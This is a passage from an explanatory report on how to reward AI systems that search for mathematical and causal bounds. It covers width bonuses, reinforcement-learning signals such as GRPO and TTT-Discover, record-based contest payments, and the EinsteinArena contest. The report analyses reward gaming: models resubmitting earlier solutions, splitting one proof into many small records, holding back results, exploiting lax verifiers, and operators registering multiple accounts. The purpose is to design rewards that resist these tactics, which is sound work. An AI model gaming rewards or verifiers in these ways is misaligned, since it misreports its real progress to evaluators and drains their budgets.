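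| Also has witness models at 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 333 | 0.006 |

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies the related problem of choosing a score with a limited range to give forecasters the strongest incentive to gather information. It finds that a score chosen without regard to the forecaster's prior beliefs can fall short of the best one by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Five reward shapes

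The evaluator can convert width into a reward in several ways. The following table compares five on the intervals from the school example:

| Interval | Linear: 1 − w/2 | Logarithmic: ln(2/w) | Inverse: 1/w | Share of a baseline: 1 − w/0.6, at least 0 | Distance to the inner interval: 1 − (w − 0.3)/1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.59 |
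| [0, 0.7] | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.76 |
| [0.1, 0.7] | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.82 |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.85 | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The baseline in the fifth column is the width of the natural bounds, which the evaluator can calculate without help. The last column uses the two witness models at 0.4 and 0.7, so the inner interval has width 0.3.

All five rewards are highest for the sharp bound, but they differ in how much less they give the natural bounds. Under the linear reward, the natural bounds receive 82% of what the sharp bound receives, so simple arithmetic is enough to get most of the reward. They receive half as much as the sharp bound under the inverse reward and nothing under the baseline reward.

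When the sharp width is near zero, the logarithmic and inverse rewards have no upper limit. At the second school, the effect is exactly 0.55, so the width of a valid bound equals its looseness. A prover who shrinks the width exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per hour and receives 100 × ln(2/w) earns another 50 every hour indefinitely. With the inverse reward, the total grows by about 65% every hour. To cap the reward, the evaluator can treat any width below a chosen minimum, such as 0.001, as equal to that minimum. The prover then has no reason to tighten the bound further, but such small improvements rarely matter.

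When the sharp width is large, the inverse reward pays very little for progress. Going from a width of 0.4 to 0.3 earns 0.83, while going from 1.6 to 1.5 earns 0.04. A prover who has reason to expect a wide answer may therefore not bother to look for it. The linear reward pays the same for both steps. With the logarithmic reward, the looseness at which the prover stops depends on the sharp width w\*. If the reward is β × ln(2/w), an hour's work at looseness l earns βkl/(w\* + l), so the prover stops at

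l = c·w\*/(βk − c),

provided that βk is greater than c. With β = 100, k = 0.5 and c = 1, that is about 2% of the sharp width: 0.006 at the school, and 0.015 for the Oregon bounds on emergency visits, which are sharp at a width of 0.739. The logarithmic reward is therefore suitable when the evaluator cares about looseness relative to the sharp width, and the linear one when a percentage point is worth the same everywhere.

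Across questions, a reward based on width alone ranks the school's loose natural bounds above Oregon's sharp ones. With the natural bounds as the baseline, both earn nothing, which is reasonable because neither prover has improved on a standard method. Only a reward based on distance to the inner interval ranks them correctly. If the evaluator has witness models at both ends of the Oregon bounds, those bounds earn the full reward of 1, while the school's natural bounds earn 0.82.

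However, this reward depends on the quality of the witnesses. If the evaluator has only the school's witnesses at 0.5 and 0.6, the sharp bound earns 0.89. The evaluator should also fix the inner interval before the contest, because otherwise a prover's reward would change whenever someone else found a new witness. The evaluator should calculate the baseline too, since a prover who chose it would choose a wide one.

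Linear interval scores also change with the unit of measurement, as Greenberg (2018) notes in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. For the same b, the bonus on a question about pass rates would be a hundred times as large in percentage points as in shares. Greenberg discusses a logarithmic score based on the ratio of the upper end to the lower end, which doesn't depend on units but fails for quantities that can be zero or negative, as most treatment effects can. The logarithm of the width avoids this problem. Changing the units shifts it by a constant, which cancels when the evaluator compares the width with a baseline in the same units.

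### Endpoints, thresholds and gaps

The basic result requires only that an interval get a smaller reward than any narrower interval inside it. The reward doesn't have to depend on width, so the evaluator can reward each end separately, with a higher rate for the end that matters more. With a rate of 150 for the lower end and 50 for the upper end, and with k and c as before at both ends, the prover stops 0.013 short of the sharp lower end and 0.04 short of the sharp upper end.

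Separate payments for the lower and upper ends also help provers who are good at only one. Suppose one prover submits [0.4, 1], which has width 0.6, and another submits [−1, 0.7], which has width 1.7. Both intervals are valid, so the effect must lie in their overlap, which is the sharp bound. But a reward based on width would pay the first prover no more than it would pay for the natural bounds, and would pay the second almost nothing.

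The lower and upper ends are easiest to reward separately with a linear reward. With the inverse reward, the value of a better lower end depends on the upper end. Raising the lower end from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the reward by 1.67 if the upper end is 0.7, but only by 0.56 if it is 1.

When a decision depends on a threshold, such as the 30 percentage points at which the course is worth its cost, the evaluator can pay a fixed prize for a lower end of at least 0.3, which settles the decision. Raising the lower end from 0.1 to 0.25 doesn't earn the prize, because it leaves the decision open. An upper end below 0.3 should earn the same prize, since it settles the decision too, and provers would otherwise search only for evidence in favour of the course.

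A prize alone gives provers no reason to narrow the interval when neither result is provable. If the sharp bound were [0.25, 0.7], for example, no prover could win the prize, and the evaluator might receive only vacuous answers. Adding a small reward that grows as the interval narrows fixes this. The total reward then falls whenever the interval widens, and it rises most where narrowing changes the decision.

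Identified sets with gaps need a measure other than total length. In the earlier example where the effect is either 0.4 or 0.7, the sets {0.4, 0.7} and {0.4, 0.55, 0.7} both have length zero, so a bonus based on length gives a prover no reason to rule out 0.55.

The evaluator can instead list the values from −1.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and reward the prover for each one it proves impossible. Of these 201 values, [0.4, 0.7] rules out 170, {0.4, 0.55, 0.7} rules out 198 and {0.4, 0.7} rules out 199. This reward ignores improvements that fall between two listed values, so the list should be as fine as the evaluator's purpose requires.

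### When easy questions take all the effort

A prover with many questions to choose from will work on whichever one earns the most for the next hour. With b = 100 and k = 0.5, the first hour on a question with a looseness of 1 earns about 39. At the school, the last hour before the looseness reaches 0.02 earns about 1.3. A prover with enough new questions will therefore narrow the bound on each one a little without finishing any.

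The formula for the final looseness still applies if c includes what the prover could have earned on other questions. If an hour on those questions earns 10, the prover stops working on the school's bound at a looseness of 10/(100 × 0.5) = 0.2. Doubling the bonus for every question doesn't change this stopping point, because an hour on the other questions then earns 20. To get a tighter bound for the school, the evaluator has to raise the school's bonus relative to the others.

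Greenberg recommends limiting the points for any one question so that forecasters don't concentrate on a few questions with enormous rewards. The limit helps with an inverse reward, because a prover could otherwise spend all their time on a single question whose best possible width is zero. It doesn't stop provers from neglecting hard questions in favor of easy ones, since a prover who reaches the limit on one easy question can move on to another.

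*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) considers payments for several tasks together. In one type of rule, the evaluator adds up the points for all tasks, subtracts a fixed number and pays the result, but never less than zero or more than the budget. Suppose there are ten questions worth up to 10 points each, and six are easy. If the evaluator subtracts 60 points, a prover who answers only the easy questions earns nothing, and each further point from a hard question is paid in full. But the evaluator may not know which of the other four questions are hard and which are impossible. If the standard bounds for all four are already sharp, no prover can earn anything, and one who suspects this won't answer the easy questions either.

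Using a separate baseline for each question avoids that risk. The evaluator first runs a standard method on every question and rewards only bounds narrower than the ones it produces. Easy gains then get no bonus, and each hard question keeps its own reward. An evaluator who runs the AI models can also fix the computing time for each question. The prover then can't shift effort from a hard question to an easier one, so the bonus only has to make a narrower bound worth more than a wider one.

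## Using narrowness as a training signal

Developers can also use the reward to train the prover. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For bounds, the score can be a width bonus such as 1 − w/2 for valid intervals and zero for invalid ones.

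Some systems grade failures more finely. In ThetaEvolve, which Wang and colleagues built to train small language models on open mathematical problems, a model tries to improve programs that search for better bounds. An invalid solution scores −0.1, a program that crashes scores −0.2, and a program that repeats an earlier one scores −0.3. Without the last penalty, the model could keep earning the reward for the best solution so far by resubmitting it.

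### Why average reward favours mediocre bounds

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Suppose a model can answer the school's question in two ways. It can give the natural bounds [0.1, 0.7] every time, for a reward of 0.70. Or it can try to sort the pupils into types, which produces the sharp bounds [0.4, 0.7] in one attempt out of ten and an invalid interval in the other nine, for an average reward of 0.085. Training on the average therefore makes the model more likely to give the natural bounds. But the evaluator needs the sharp bounds only once, and fifty attempts at sorting the pupils would find them with a probability of 99.5%.

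The harder argument would have to succeed more than 82% of the time to earn a higher average reward. With the inverse reward 1/w, the threshold falls to 50%. If the natural bounds are the baseline and earn nothing, any chance of success is enough.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, point out that models are usually trained to perform well on average when people use them. Someone who wants a new record on one problem can discard the model afterwards, so it doesn't matter if nearly all of its attempts fail.

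Another difficulty is that late improvements barely change the reward. In one of their problems, the reward is proportional to 1 divided by an upper bound. Lowering that bound from 1.50317 to 1.50286 beat the previous record but raised the reward by only 0.02%.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by stretching the scale. For a bound s that should be as low as possible, ThetaEvolve can use the reward

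3 × ((U − s)/(U − L))^α,

where the researchers choose U, L and α by hand. Any s below L earns the maximum, and any s above U earns nothing. On the third autocorrelation inequality, they first set U = 3.2, L = 1.4557 and α = 3. Training then improved the best result of a model with 8 billion parameters from 1.5084 to 1.4930. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 1.6231 at best, compared with 1.6123 without training, although its average result improved. It did better, at 1.6053, when they narrowed the range to between 1.5 and 2.5 and set α to 1.

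For a causal bound, L would have to be a guess at the sharp width, and the model would earn no further reward for narrowing its intervals beyond that guess. Wang and colleagues recommend running the model before training and choosing the limits from its scores, but those scores show only what the model can already do.

### Comparing attempts within a batch

The evaluator can compare attempts with one another instead of guessing. ThetaEvolve's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes similar attempts more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

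Suppose the model submits four of the school's valid intervals. Their average reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.125:

| Interval | Width | Reward (1 − w/2) | Reward minus average | Divided by 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.175 | −1.4 |
| [0, 0.7] | 0.7 | 0.65 | −0.025 | −0.2 |
| [0.1, 0.7] | 0.6 | 0.70 | +0.025 | +0.2 |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.3 | 0.85 | +0.175 | +1.4 |

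The last column stays the same if we double every reward or add the same number to each, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the best possible width or what reward that width should earn.

But if an invalid interval with a reward of zero replaces [0, 1], the average falls to 0.55 and the standard deviation rises to 0.33. The results for the three valid intervals are then +0.31, +0.46 and +0.92, so training encourages all of them, including [0, 0.7]. When most attempts are invalid, almost any valid interval scores above the average, and training encourages it even if it is wide.

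The comparison also can't reveal an argument that every attempt has missed. If all four attempts give [0.1, 0.7], each gets a result of zero and the model learns nothing, just as if all four had given the sharp bound. Four intervals with widths of 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 get the same results as the four in the table, because each is 0.3 wider than its counterpart. The best of them is loose by 0.3, but training reinforces it as strongly as it would the sharp bound.

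### How TTT-Discover rewards the best attempts

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues released TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on a single problem and keeps the best solution it finds. Instead of the average reward, the training maximises

J = ln(E[e^(βR)]),

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how much the best attempts count. When β is close to zero, J ranks strategies by their average reward, and when β is very large, it ranks them by their highest reward.

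For the model that can either always give the natural bounds or try the harder argument, β = 5 gives J = 3.5 for the natural bounds and 2.1 for the harder argument. With β = 20, J is 14.0 for the natural bounds and 14.7 for the harder argument, so training favours the harder argument. The two are equal at a β of about 15.

Within a batch, each attempt gets a weight proportional to e^(βR). Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made training unstable early on, while a small β had almost no effect later, when the attempts were nearly equal. They therefore recalculate β for each group of attempts, raising it until the weights are as uneven, by a standard measure, as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally.

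For the four intervals in the table, this gives a β of about 12. The weights are 79% for the sharp bound, 13% for the natural bounds, 7% for [0, 0.7] and 1% for [0, 1]. Training encourages attempts weighted above 25%, the equal share, and discourages the rest, so it now discourages the natural bounds, which GRPO slightly encouraged.

Suppose the model has almost reached the sharp bound, and its four intervals have widths of 0.307, 0.304, 0.303 and 0.300. With β still at 12, each would get between 24% and 26% of the weight, and training would hardly distinguish between them. Recalculating β makes it a hundred times larger and restores the original weights, so small improvements near the sharp bound affect training as much as large ones did earlier.

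This makes errors in the validity check more harmful. If the checker accepts an invalid interval of width 0.01 alongside the three loose intervals in the table, that interval gets about 80% of the weight. TTT-Discover also reuses good solutions as starting points, so many later attempts could build on the same error.

A full run has 50 steps, which the system carries out as follows:

1. It picks eight earlier solutions as starting points. Each candidate's score is the best reward that any attempt starting from it has reached, plus a bonus for candidates that rank highly but have rarely served as a starting point. A solution and its own descendants cannot both be in the same batch, which keeps the starting points varied.
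2. The language model makes 64 attempts from each starting point, or 512 in total. In the mathematical problems, an attempt consists of some reasoning and a Python program that builds a new solution or improves the old one. The program may run for ten minutes.
3. A verifier calculates the bound that each solution proves and gives zero to invalid ones.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model using the exponential weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
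5. The system adds the two best new solutions from each starting point to its archive, which holds about 1,000.

The model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download and train. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate the cost at about $500 per problem.

They tested the parts separately on a task where the model writes a program for a graphics processor and the reward depends on its speed. Each variant made the same number of attempts:

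| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, recalculated β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential weights, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential weights, recalculated β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions made the largest difference. With reuse, training on the average reward barely helped, while training on the best attempts cut the time by about 40%. Without reuse, neither kind of training helped much. These results come from only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker variants. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a trained model that always started from the same initial program did worse than an untrained model that could build on earlier programs.

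### What a step function can prove

The problem with the bound of 1.50286 is the first autocorrelation inequality, which mathematicians use to study how large a set of numbers can be when no two pairs from it have the same sum. Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Convolving f with itself gives another function, f∗f. The constant C₁ is the largest number for which

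highest value of f∗f ≥ C₁ × (integral of f)²

holds for every such f. If we divide the highest value by the squared integral for any one function, C₁ cannot exceed the result, so a single function proves an upper bound.

Step functions are convenient because a computer can find the highest value exactly. For n steps of equal width, it multiplies every height by every height and adds up the products whose positions have the same sum. The bound is 2n times the largest of these totals, divided by the square of the sum of the heights. A single step of height 1 gives a bound of 2 × 1/1² = 2. Two steps with heights 2 and 1 give totals of 4, 4 and 1, so the bound is 4 × 4/3² ≈ 1.778. The evaluator can check a function with 30,000 steps in the same way.

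| Upper bound on C₁ | Obtained by | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50973 | Máté Matolcsi and Carlos Vinuesa (2010) | Numerical search over step functions |
| 1.5053 | AlphaEvolve, first version | Language models that revise search programs |
| 1.50317 | AlphaEvolve, second version | The same, with a hint from mathematicians |
| 1.50314 | ThetaEvolve | Small changes to AlphaEvolve's function |
| 1.50286 | TTT-Discover | A new function with 30,000 steps |

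AlphaEvolve uses rewards to select programs and doesn't train the language models that write them. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the system gives each search program the best function found so far and a fixed amount of time to improve on it. It scores the program by the best function it produces, then uses high-scoring programs to create the next round. The system also received a hint about a method that Matolcsi and Vinuesa had used to choose the direction in which to change a function.

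ThetaEvolve set its record by starting from AlphaEvolve's best function and making mostly small changes. Wang and colleagues suspect that this function is a local optimum, which no small change can improve much. TTT-Discover started from random functions and found one with a different shape from AlphaEvolve's. Reusing an earlier search's result speeds up a new search, but it can also limit the new search in the same way.

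These results don't transfer directly to causal bounds. C₁ is the lowest value that the ratio can approach, so constructing any one function proves that C₁ is no higher than that function's ratio. In a causal problem, constructing a witness model extends only the inner interval, while a valid outer bound requires an argument about every population. A developer could use TTT-Discover's reward to train a model to find extreme witness models, but to train it on outer bounds, the verifier would have to check certificates instead.

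The closer parallel is a lower bound on C₁, which has to hold for every function. In *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, Kim and Pilanci (2026) raised this bound from 1.28 to 1.2937. One AI agent proposed conditions that every permitted function must satisfy, and another checked the proofs and looked for counterexamples. Each valid condition shrinks the set of possibilities and can raise the bound. A list of weights certifies the final number, much like the weights for the school's table, but people still had to review the proofs that the conditions are valid.

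At one stage the first agent considered only symmetric functions and proved a bound of 1.344. The second agent accepted the proof but pointed out that the result didn't apply to asymmetric functions. A reward based only on the bound's value would have favoured this result over the later 1.2937, which holds for all functions.

C₁ therefore lies between 1.2937 and 1.50286. The four improvements in the table lowered the upper bound by a total of 0.007, and Kim and Pilanci raised the lower bound by 0.014. The gap is still about 0.21, so neither bound is necessarily close to the true value.

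### Reward design, formulation and computing power

To find out whether training was worthwhile, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with two other methods that used the same language model and the same number of attempts (25,600). One made each attempt independently and kept the best. The other was OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

They also tried a second autocorrelation problem. Take the average height of f∗f, giving more weight to places where it is high, and divide by its highest value. In symbols, the ratio is

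∫(f∗f)² / (∫f∗f × max f∗f).

The ratio would be 1 if f∗f were flat wherever it isn't zero. C₂ is the highest value the ratio can approach, so the ratio for any one function is a lower bound on C₂.

| Method | Upper bound on C₁ (lower is better) | Lower bound on C₂ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,600 separate attempts | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | 1.50286 | 0.9591 |
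| AlphaEvolve, second version | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |

With the same budget, TTT-Discover beat both methods on both problems. The comparison with OpenEvolve is less certain, because its long prompts often left the model too little space to finish its answer. On C₂, TTT-Discover did not beat AlphaEvolve, which used different language models and a function with 50,000 steps.

The number of attempts alone doesn't explain the results for C₁. The 25,600 separate attempts did not match the human record of 1.50973. Georgiev and colleagues beat the earlier record by running AlphaEvolve many times with a cheap language model, for a few dollars in model fees, although their prompts and search code were different.

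Gideoni, Risi and Gal (first released February 2026) question how much elaborate search methods add in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. The first method asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The second generates 20 programs per round and shows the model three chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

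The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. For C₁, the second method reached 1.519, ShinkaEvolve 1.522 and the first method 1.535, all worse than the human record. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. ShinkaEvolve doesn't train its language models, so the study doesn't test TTT-Discover's reward. But it shows that a result from a complicated system is weak evidence for the system's design unless someone has tried a simple method with the same model, prompt and budget.

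Prompts can make a large difference too. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice, but in one of three when it gave only a basic description of the problem.

Changing the formulation of a problem helped more than changing the search method. In another of the nine problems, a function's shape depends on four adjustable numbers. ShinkaEvolve, AlphaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight adjustable numbers and rescaled the formulas to reduce rounding errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by a further 0.0039, about twenty times the earlier improvement from search.

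Every attempt at a bound can be far from the true value, as happened with C₂. Later searches had raised its lower bound only to 0.9637 by November 2026, and the gains had become tiny. Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026) proved in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* that C₂ is exactly 1. A reward based on comparing attempts with each other would have given them the same scores if C₂ had been 0.964.

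Their proof, most of which ChatGPT models found, treats the heights of a step function as the coefficients of a polynomial. The heights 2 and 1 become 2 + z, whose square, 4 + 4z + z², has as its coefficients the totals 4, 4 and 1 from the earlier calculation. The proof constructs polynomials whose squares have long runs of equal coefficients, which make f∗f flat over long stretches. In the explicit version, the function that guarantees a ratio above 0.99 has more than 10^(10^26) steps. No program could list that many heights, so a verifier that accepts only lists of heights could not have checked this solution, whatever reward it offered.

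Certificate rules can limit how narrow causal bounds get in the same way, as in the school example when the rules allow only arguments about the two pass rates. So when a model's attempts all stop at about the same width, the evaluator should try a broader certificate format before training the model further, and should give a simple method the same format to see whether the training helps.

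## Paying provers for beating each other's bounds

A record rule pays only for improvements on the narrowest interval verified so far. If ten provers submit [0.4, 0.7], a width bonus pays all ten, while a record rule pays only the first to submit. The evaluator still has to decide how much to pay for each improvement, and some payment schemes reward provers for holding results back.

### Paying for records or for width

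Suppose the record for the school is [0, 1] and a prover has already worked out the sharp bound. The prover can submit it at once, or release the wider intervals from the running example first. The table compares a prize of 10 for every new record with a payment of 100 for each unit of width removed:

| Submission | Width falls from | To | Prize per record | Payment for width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
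| [0, 0.7] | 1.0 | 0.7 | 10 | 30 |
| [0.1, 0.7] | 0.7 | 0.6 | 10 | 10 |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 | 30 |
| **All three in turn** | 1.0 | 0.3 | **30** | **70** |
| **[0.4, 0.7] at once** | 1.0 | 0.3 | **10** | **70** |

If each record earns the same prize, the three steps earn three times as much as the single submission. By moving one end of the interval by only 0.01 at a time, the prover can turn the same proof into 70 records worth 700 in total.

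Releasing a bound in steps still pays more when the prover is impatient. Suppose the prover releases one step a day and values tomorrow's payment at 90% of today's. The three prizes are then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, still far more than a single prize of 10. If instead a rival has a 20% chance each day of submitting the sharp bound, the three prizes are worth 10 + 8 + 6.4 = 24.4 on average. Delays and rivals can only reduce the extra income, because the prover collects the first prize today in any case.

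When the evaluator pays for width, a prover has reason to submit everything immediately if it discounts later payments or a rival might submit first. Submitting the bound today is worth 70, while releasing it in daily steps is worth 63.3 with the same discounting and 57.2 with the same risk from a rival.

To find all the rules under which splitting makes no difference, let p(v, w) be the payment for lowering the record from width v to width w. We need p(u, v) + p(v, w) = p(u, w) for all widths u > v > w. If s is the starting width and R(w) stands for p(s, w), this means that

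p(v, w) = R(w) − R(v).

Such a rule pays a width bonus in instalments. The function R can be linear, logarithmic or any other shape discussed earlier. Together, the provers receive R(final width) − R(s), so the evaluator can limit the total cost in advance. If the rate is 100 and the provers start from the school's natural bounds, the evaluator pays at most 60, and the total stops at 30 once a prover has submitted the sharp bound.

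Paying extra for large steps creates a different problem, because provers would then keep partial results to themselves until they had a larger reduction to submit. If the payment is 100 times the *square* of the reduction, going from 1.0 to 0.3 at once earns 49, while the three steps earn only 19.

Many contests also require a minimum improvement. A minimum of 0.1 would limit the prover in the example to seven prizes instead of 70. But if the record had a width of 0.35, nobody could win a prize for the sharp bound, because it is only 0.05 narrower. An evaluator who pays according to how much narrower a new bound is can set the minimum just high enough to exclude rounding errors, because tiny improvements earn very little.

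### Improvements at different ends

Suppose again that the record is [0, 1]. Prover A can show only that the effect is at least 0.4 and submits [0.4, 1]. Prover B can show only that it is at most 0.7 and submits [0, 0.7]. If A submits first, the record's width falls to 0.6. An evaluator that compares whole intervals then pays B nothing for an interval of width 0.7, even though B has proved a new upper bound.

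The evaluator should therefore make the overlap, [0.4, 0.7], the new record and pay B for the part that its upper end removes. This is safe once a witness model has shown that the assumptions fit the data, because both intervals then contain the whole identified set, and so does their overlap.

With a linear payment of 100 per unit, A earns 40 and B earns 30, whoever submits first. With a logarithmic payment of 100 × ln(old width / new width), A earns 51 and B earns 69 if A submits first, but A earns 85 and B earns 36 if B does. A linear payment therefore removes the incentive to time submissions when provers work on different ends. Provers who work on the same end still have to race, because one who can raise the lower end to 0.3 earns nothing if a rival has already raised it to 0.4.

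### Publishing certificates

Intersecting two provers' intervals doesn't use all the information in their proofs. If one prover uses only the uninvited pupils and the other only the invited pupils, their intervals intersect in [0, 0.7]. Anyone who can read both certificates can combine their pass rates, as the natural bounds do, and raise the lower end to 0.1.

Publishing a certificate can also cost the prover future income. Suppose the evaluator has 20 schools like this one and pays 30 per school for narrowing the natural bounds to the sharp ones. A prover who has thought of sorting pupils into types needs a day per school. If the evaluator publishes the first certificate immediately, rivals can copy the method and take most of the other 19 payments. A prover with no close rivals would therefore do better to finish all 20 schools before submitting anything.

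The evaluator can check each certificate privately, announce the new record at once and publish the certificate a few weeks later. The prover then has no reason to delay submitting. Rivals learn immediately that a better bound exists, so they know further search is worthwhile, and they can build on the method once the certificate is published.

### How many provers, and how to divide the prize

Economists who study contests disagree about whether more entrants make each one work harder. The answer depends partly on how the search proceeds. In an earlier example, each hour of search had a 1% chance of finding the argument that raises the school's lower end from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose finding it earns 150 and an hour costs 1. Until someone succeeds, an hour of search earns a prover 1.5 on average, however many rivals are searching. But with n provers searching independently, the search lasts only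 100/n hours on average, so each can expect a profit of 50/n. If preparing to enter costs 10, a sixth prover should expect to lose money.

In contests that pay only for the best solution, having more entrants also lowers each one's chance of winning. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) accept that this can lower effort, but show that the sponsor can still gain because more solvers bring more varied solutions. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects mistakes in their theory and finds that some highly skilled solvers may work harder when more rivals enter, because they expect to need a better solution to win.

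Papers also reach different conclusions about whether limiting entry makes contestants work harder. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) finds that the strongest contestant works hardest when there are only two contestants and the winner takes the whole prize. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) finds that contestants who are admitted infer that their rivals must be strong too, and that nobody works harder than they would in an open contest.

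The model in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) predicts that two contestants both do less as the gap in ability between them grows, though in the study's data only the weaker ones did. Paying for width limits this problem, since a weak prover can earn something for a small improvement even if a stronger one later beats its bound. Terwiesch and Xu likewise find that making the award depend on performance reduces the shortfall in effort that a fixed award causes.

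Splitting a prize usually weakens the incentive to win it. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) finds that more unequal prizes can raise or lower effort, depending on how common efficient contestants are. But it proves that giving the winner the whole prize is best when the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort or more slowly.

The case for sharing is stronger when nobody knows whether success is possible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contestants who become more pessimistic each time a search fails. Its two-round example applies directly to a prize for one particular bound. Suppose the evaluator offers 100 for a proof that the course raises the pass rate by at least 30 percentage points. Two provers each start out 50% confident that such a proof exists. If it does, a round of search has a 50% chance of finding it.

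A public announcement that both provers failed in a round lowers their belief to 20%. Each prover then has a 10% chance of success in the next round. A winner receives 75 on average, because the other prover may succeed in the same round and take half. Searching again is therefore worth 7.5.

Now suppose the evaluator announces nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among all who succeed. A prover who has failed once thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the other has already succeeded. In that case a proof certainly exists, and another round is worth 50% of a half share, or 25. In the other five cases it is worth 7.5, so the average is about 10.4. Here is the value of a second round under all four combinations:

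| | Evaluator announces results after each round | Evaluator announces results at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes everything | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| All who succeed share equally | 7.5 | 10.4 |

If a round costs 9, the provers search a second time only when the evaluator both keeps results secret and divides the prize. Secrecy alone weakens the incentive to search, because a prover may be looking for a proof that has already won someone else the prize. Halac and colleagues show that combining the two is better when the innovation is valuable enough, and that adding contestants can then raise the chance of success. An evaluator could use this combination for a difficult target by running the contest in sealed rounds.

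These results apply fairly well to people or companies who enter their own AI agents in a public contest, since they choose how much computing time to buy and want to win. They apply less well to an evaluator's own models. The evaluator sets the computing time, so a crowded contest doesn't reduce effort unless training has taught the models to stop early. Prizes per record still cause a problem, though. If a developer trains a model on its total reward over several submissions, and each record earns a prize, training will reinforce releasing a bound in small steps, even if the model doesn't understand why this increases its reward.

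Contest theory also tends to treat contestants as separate people with independent luck. But copies of one AI model often fail on the same problem for the same reason, and an operator can enter many copies under different names. Under equal sharing, if two provers find the proof and one has registered nine accounts, that prover collects 90 of the 100 units. When the evaluator pays for width, extra accounts earn nothing, because the total doesn't depend on how many accounts submit.

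### EinsteinArena

The best-documented contest of this kind among AI agents is EinsteinArena, a website that the company Together AI opened on 19 March 2026. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents from different operators compete there on open mathematical problems.

Each problem has a verifier, a program that scores submitted solutions. Agents can download the verifier and test solutions on their own computers before submitting. They can also download their rivals' best solutions. A leaderboard lists each agent's best score, and an agent takes first place only if it beats the current leader by a minimum amount set for that problem. On a discussion board, agents ask questions, report failed attempts and post constructions that don't work yet. To register, an agent has to solve a computational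 puzzle, so creating accounts in bulk takes a lot of computation, but operators don't have to identify themselves.

By May 2026 the site listed 15 problems, and its agents held new records on 11 of them. Six of these records show how much the improvements differed in size:

| Problem | Better if | Previous best | EinsteinArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 604 |
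| Lower bound on the density of primes, relative to its known value of 1 | higher | 0.92129 | 0.99490 |
| Peak size of a polynomial with coefficients of 1 and −1, rescaled | lower | 1.34093 | 1.28093 |
| Lower bound on the constant C₂ | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Upper bound on the constant C₁ | lower | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 |
| Total radius of 21 circles in a rectangle | higher | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 |

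Some of these gains had little to do with competition on the site. Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026) reports that the company's own agents had reached 0.994179 on the prime problem and 1.280932 on the polynomial problem before the site opened. They also held the record on the Erdős minimum overlap problem, which concerns how small the overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement can be. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that more than ten rival agents submitted 22 constructions for that problem and opened 37 discussion threads without beating the record. SimpleTES, a separate AI system, later beat it.

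Whether a result counts as a new record can also depend on what others have published. For C₂, the company lists AlphaEvolve's 0.9610 as the previous best public result, but notes that another system had reported 0.96258 without releasing its solution. The site's 0.9626 is a much smaller improvement over that number. The public can't check an unpublished solution, so an evaluator has good reason to ignore it, but its existence makes the record less informative about how hard the problem is.

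The verifiers have weaknesses too. A solution to the prime problem must satisfy a condition at every point, but the verifier tests only ten million random points, so it can miss a violation. For the third autocorrelation inequality, the site uses the same misplaced absolute value as AlphaEvolve's code, so its record of 1.4523 is not a bound for the original inequality.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

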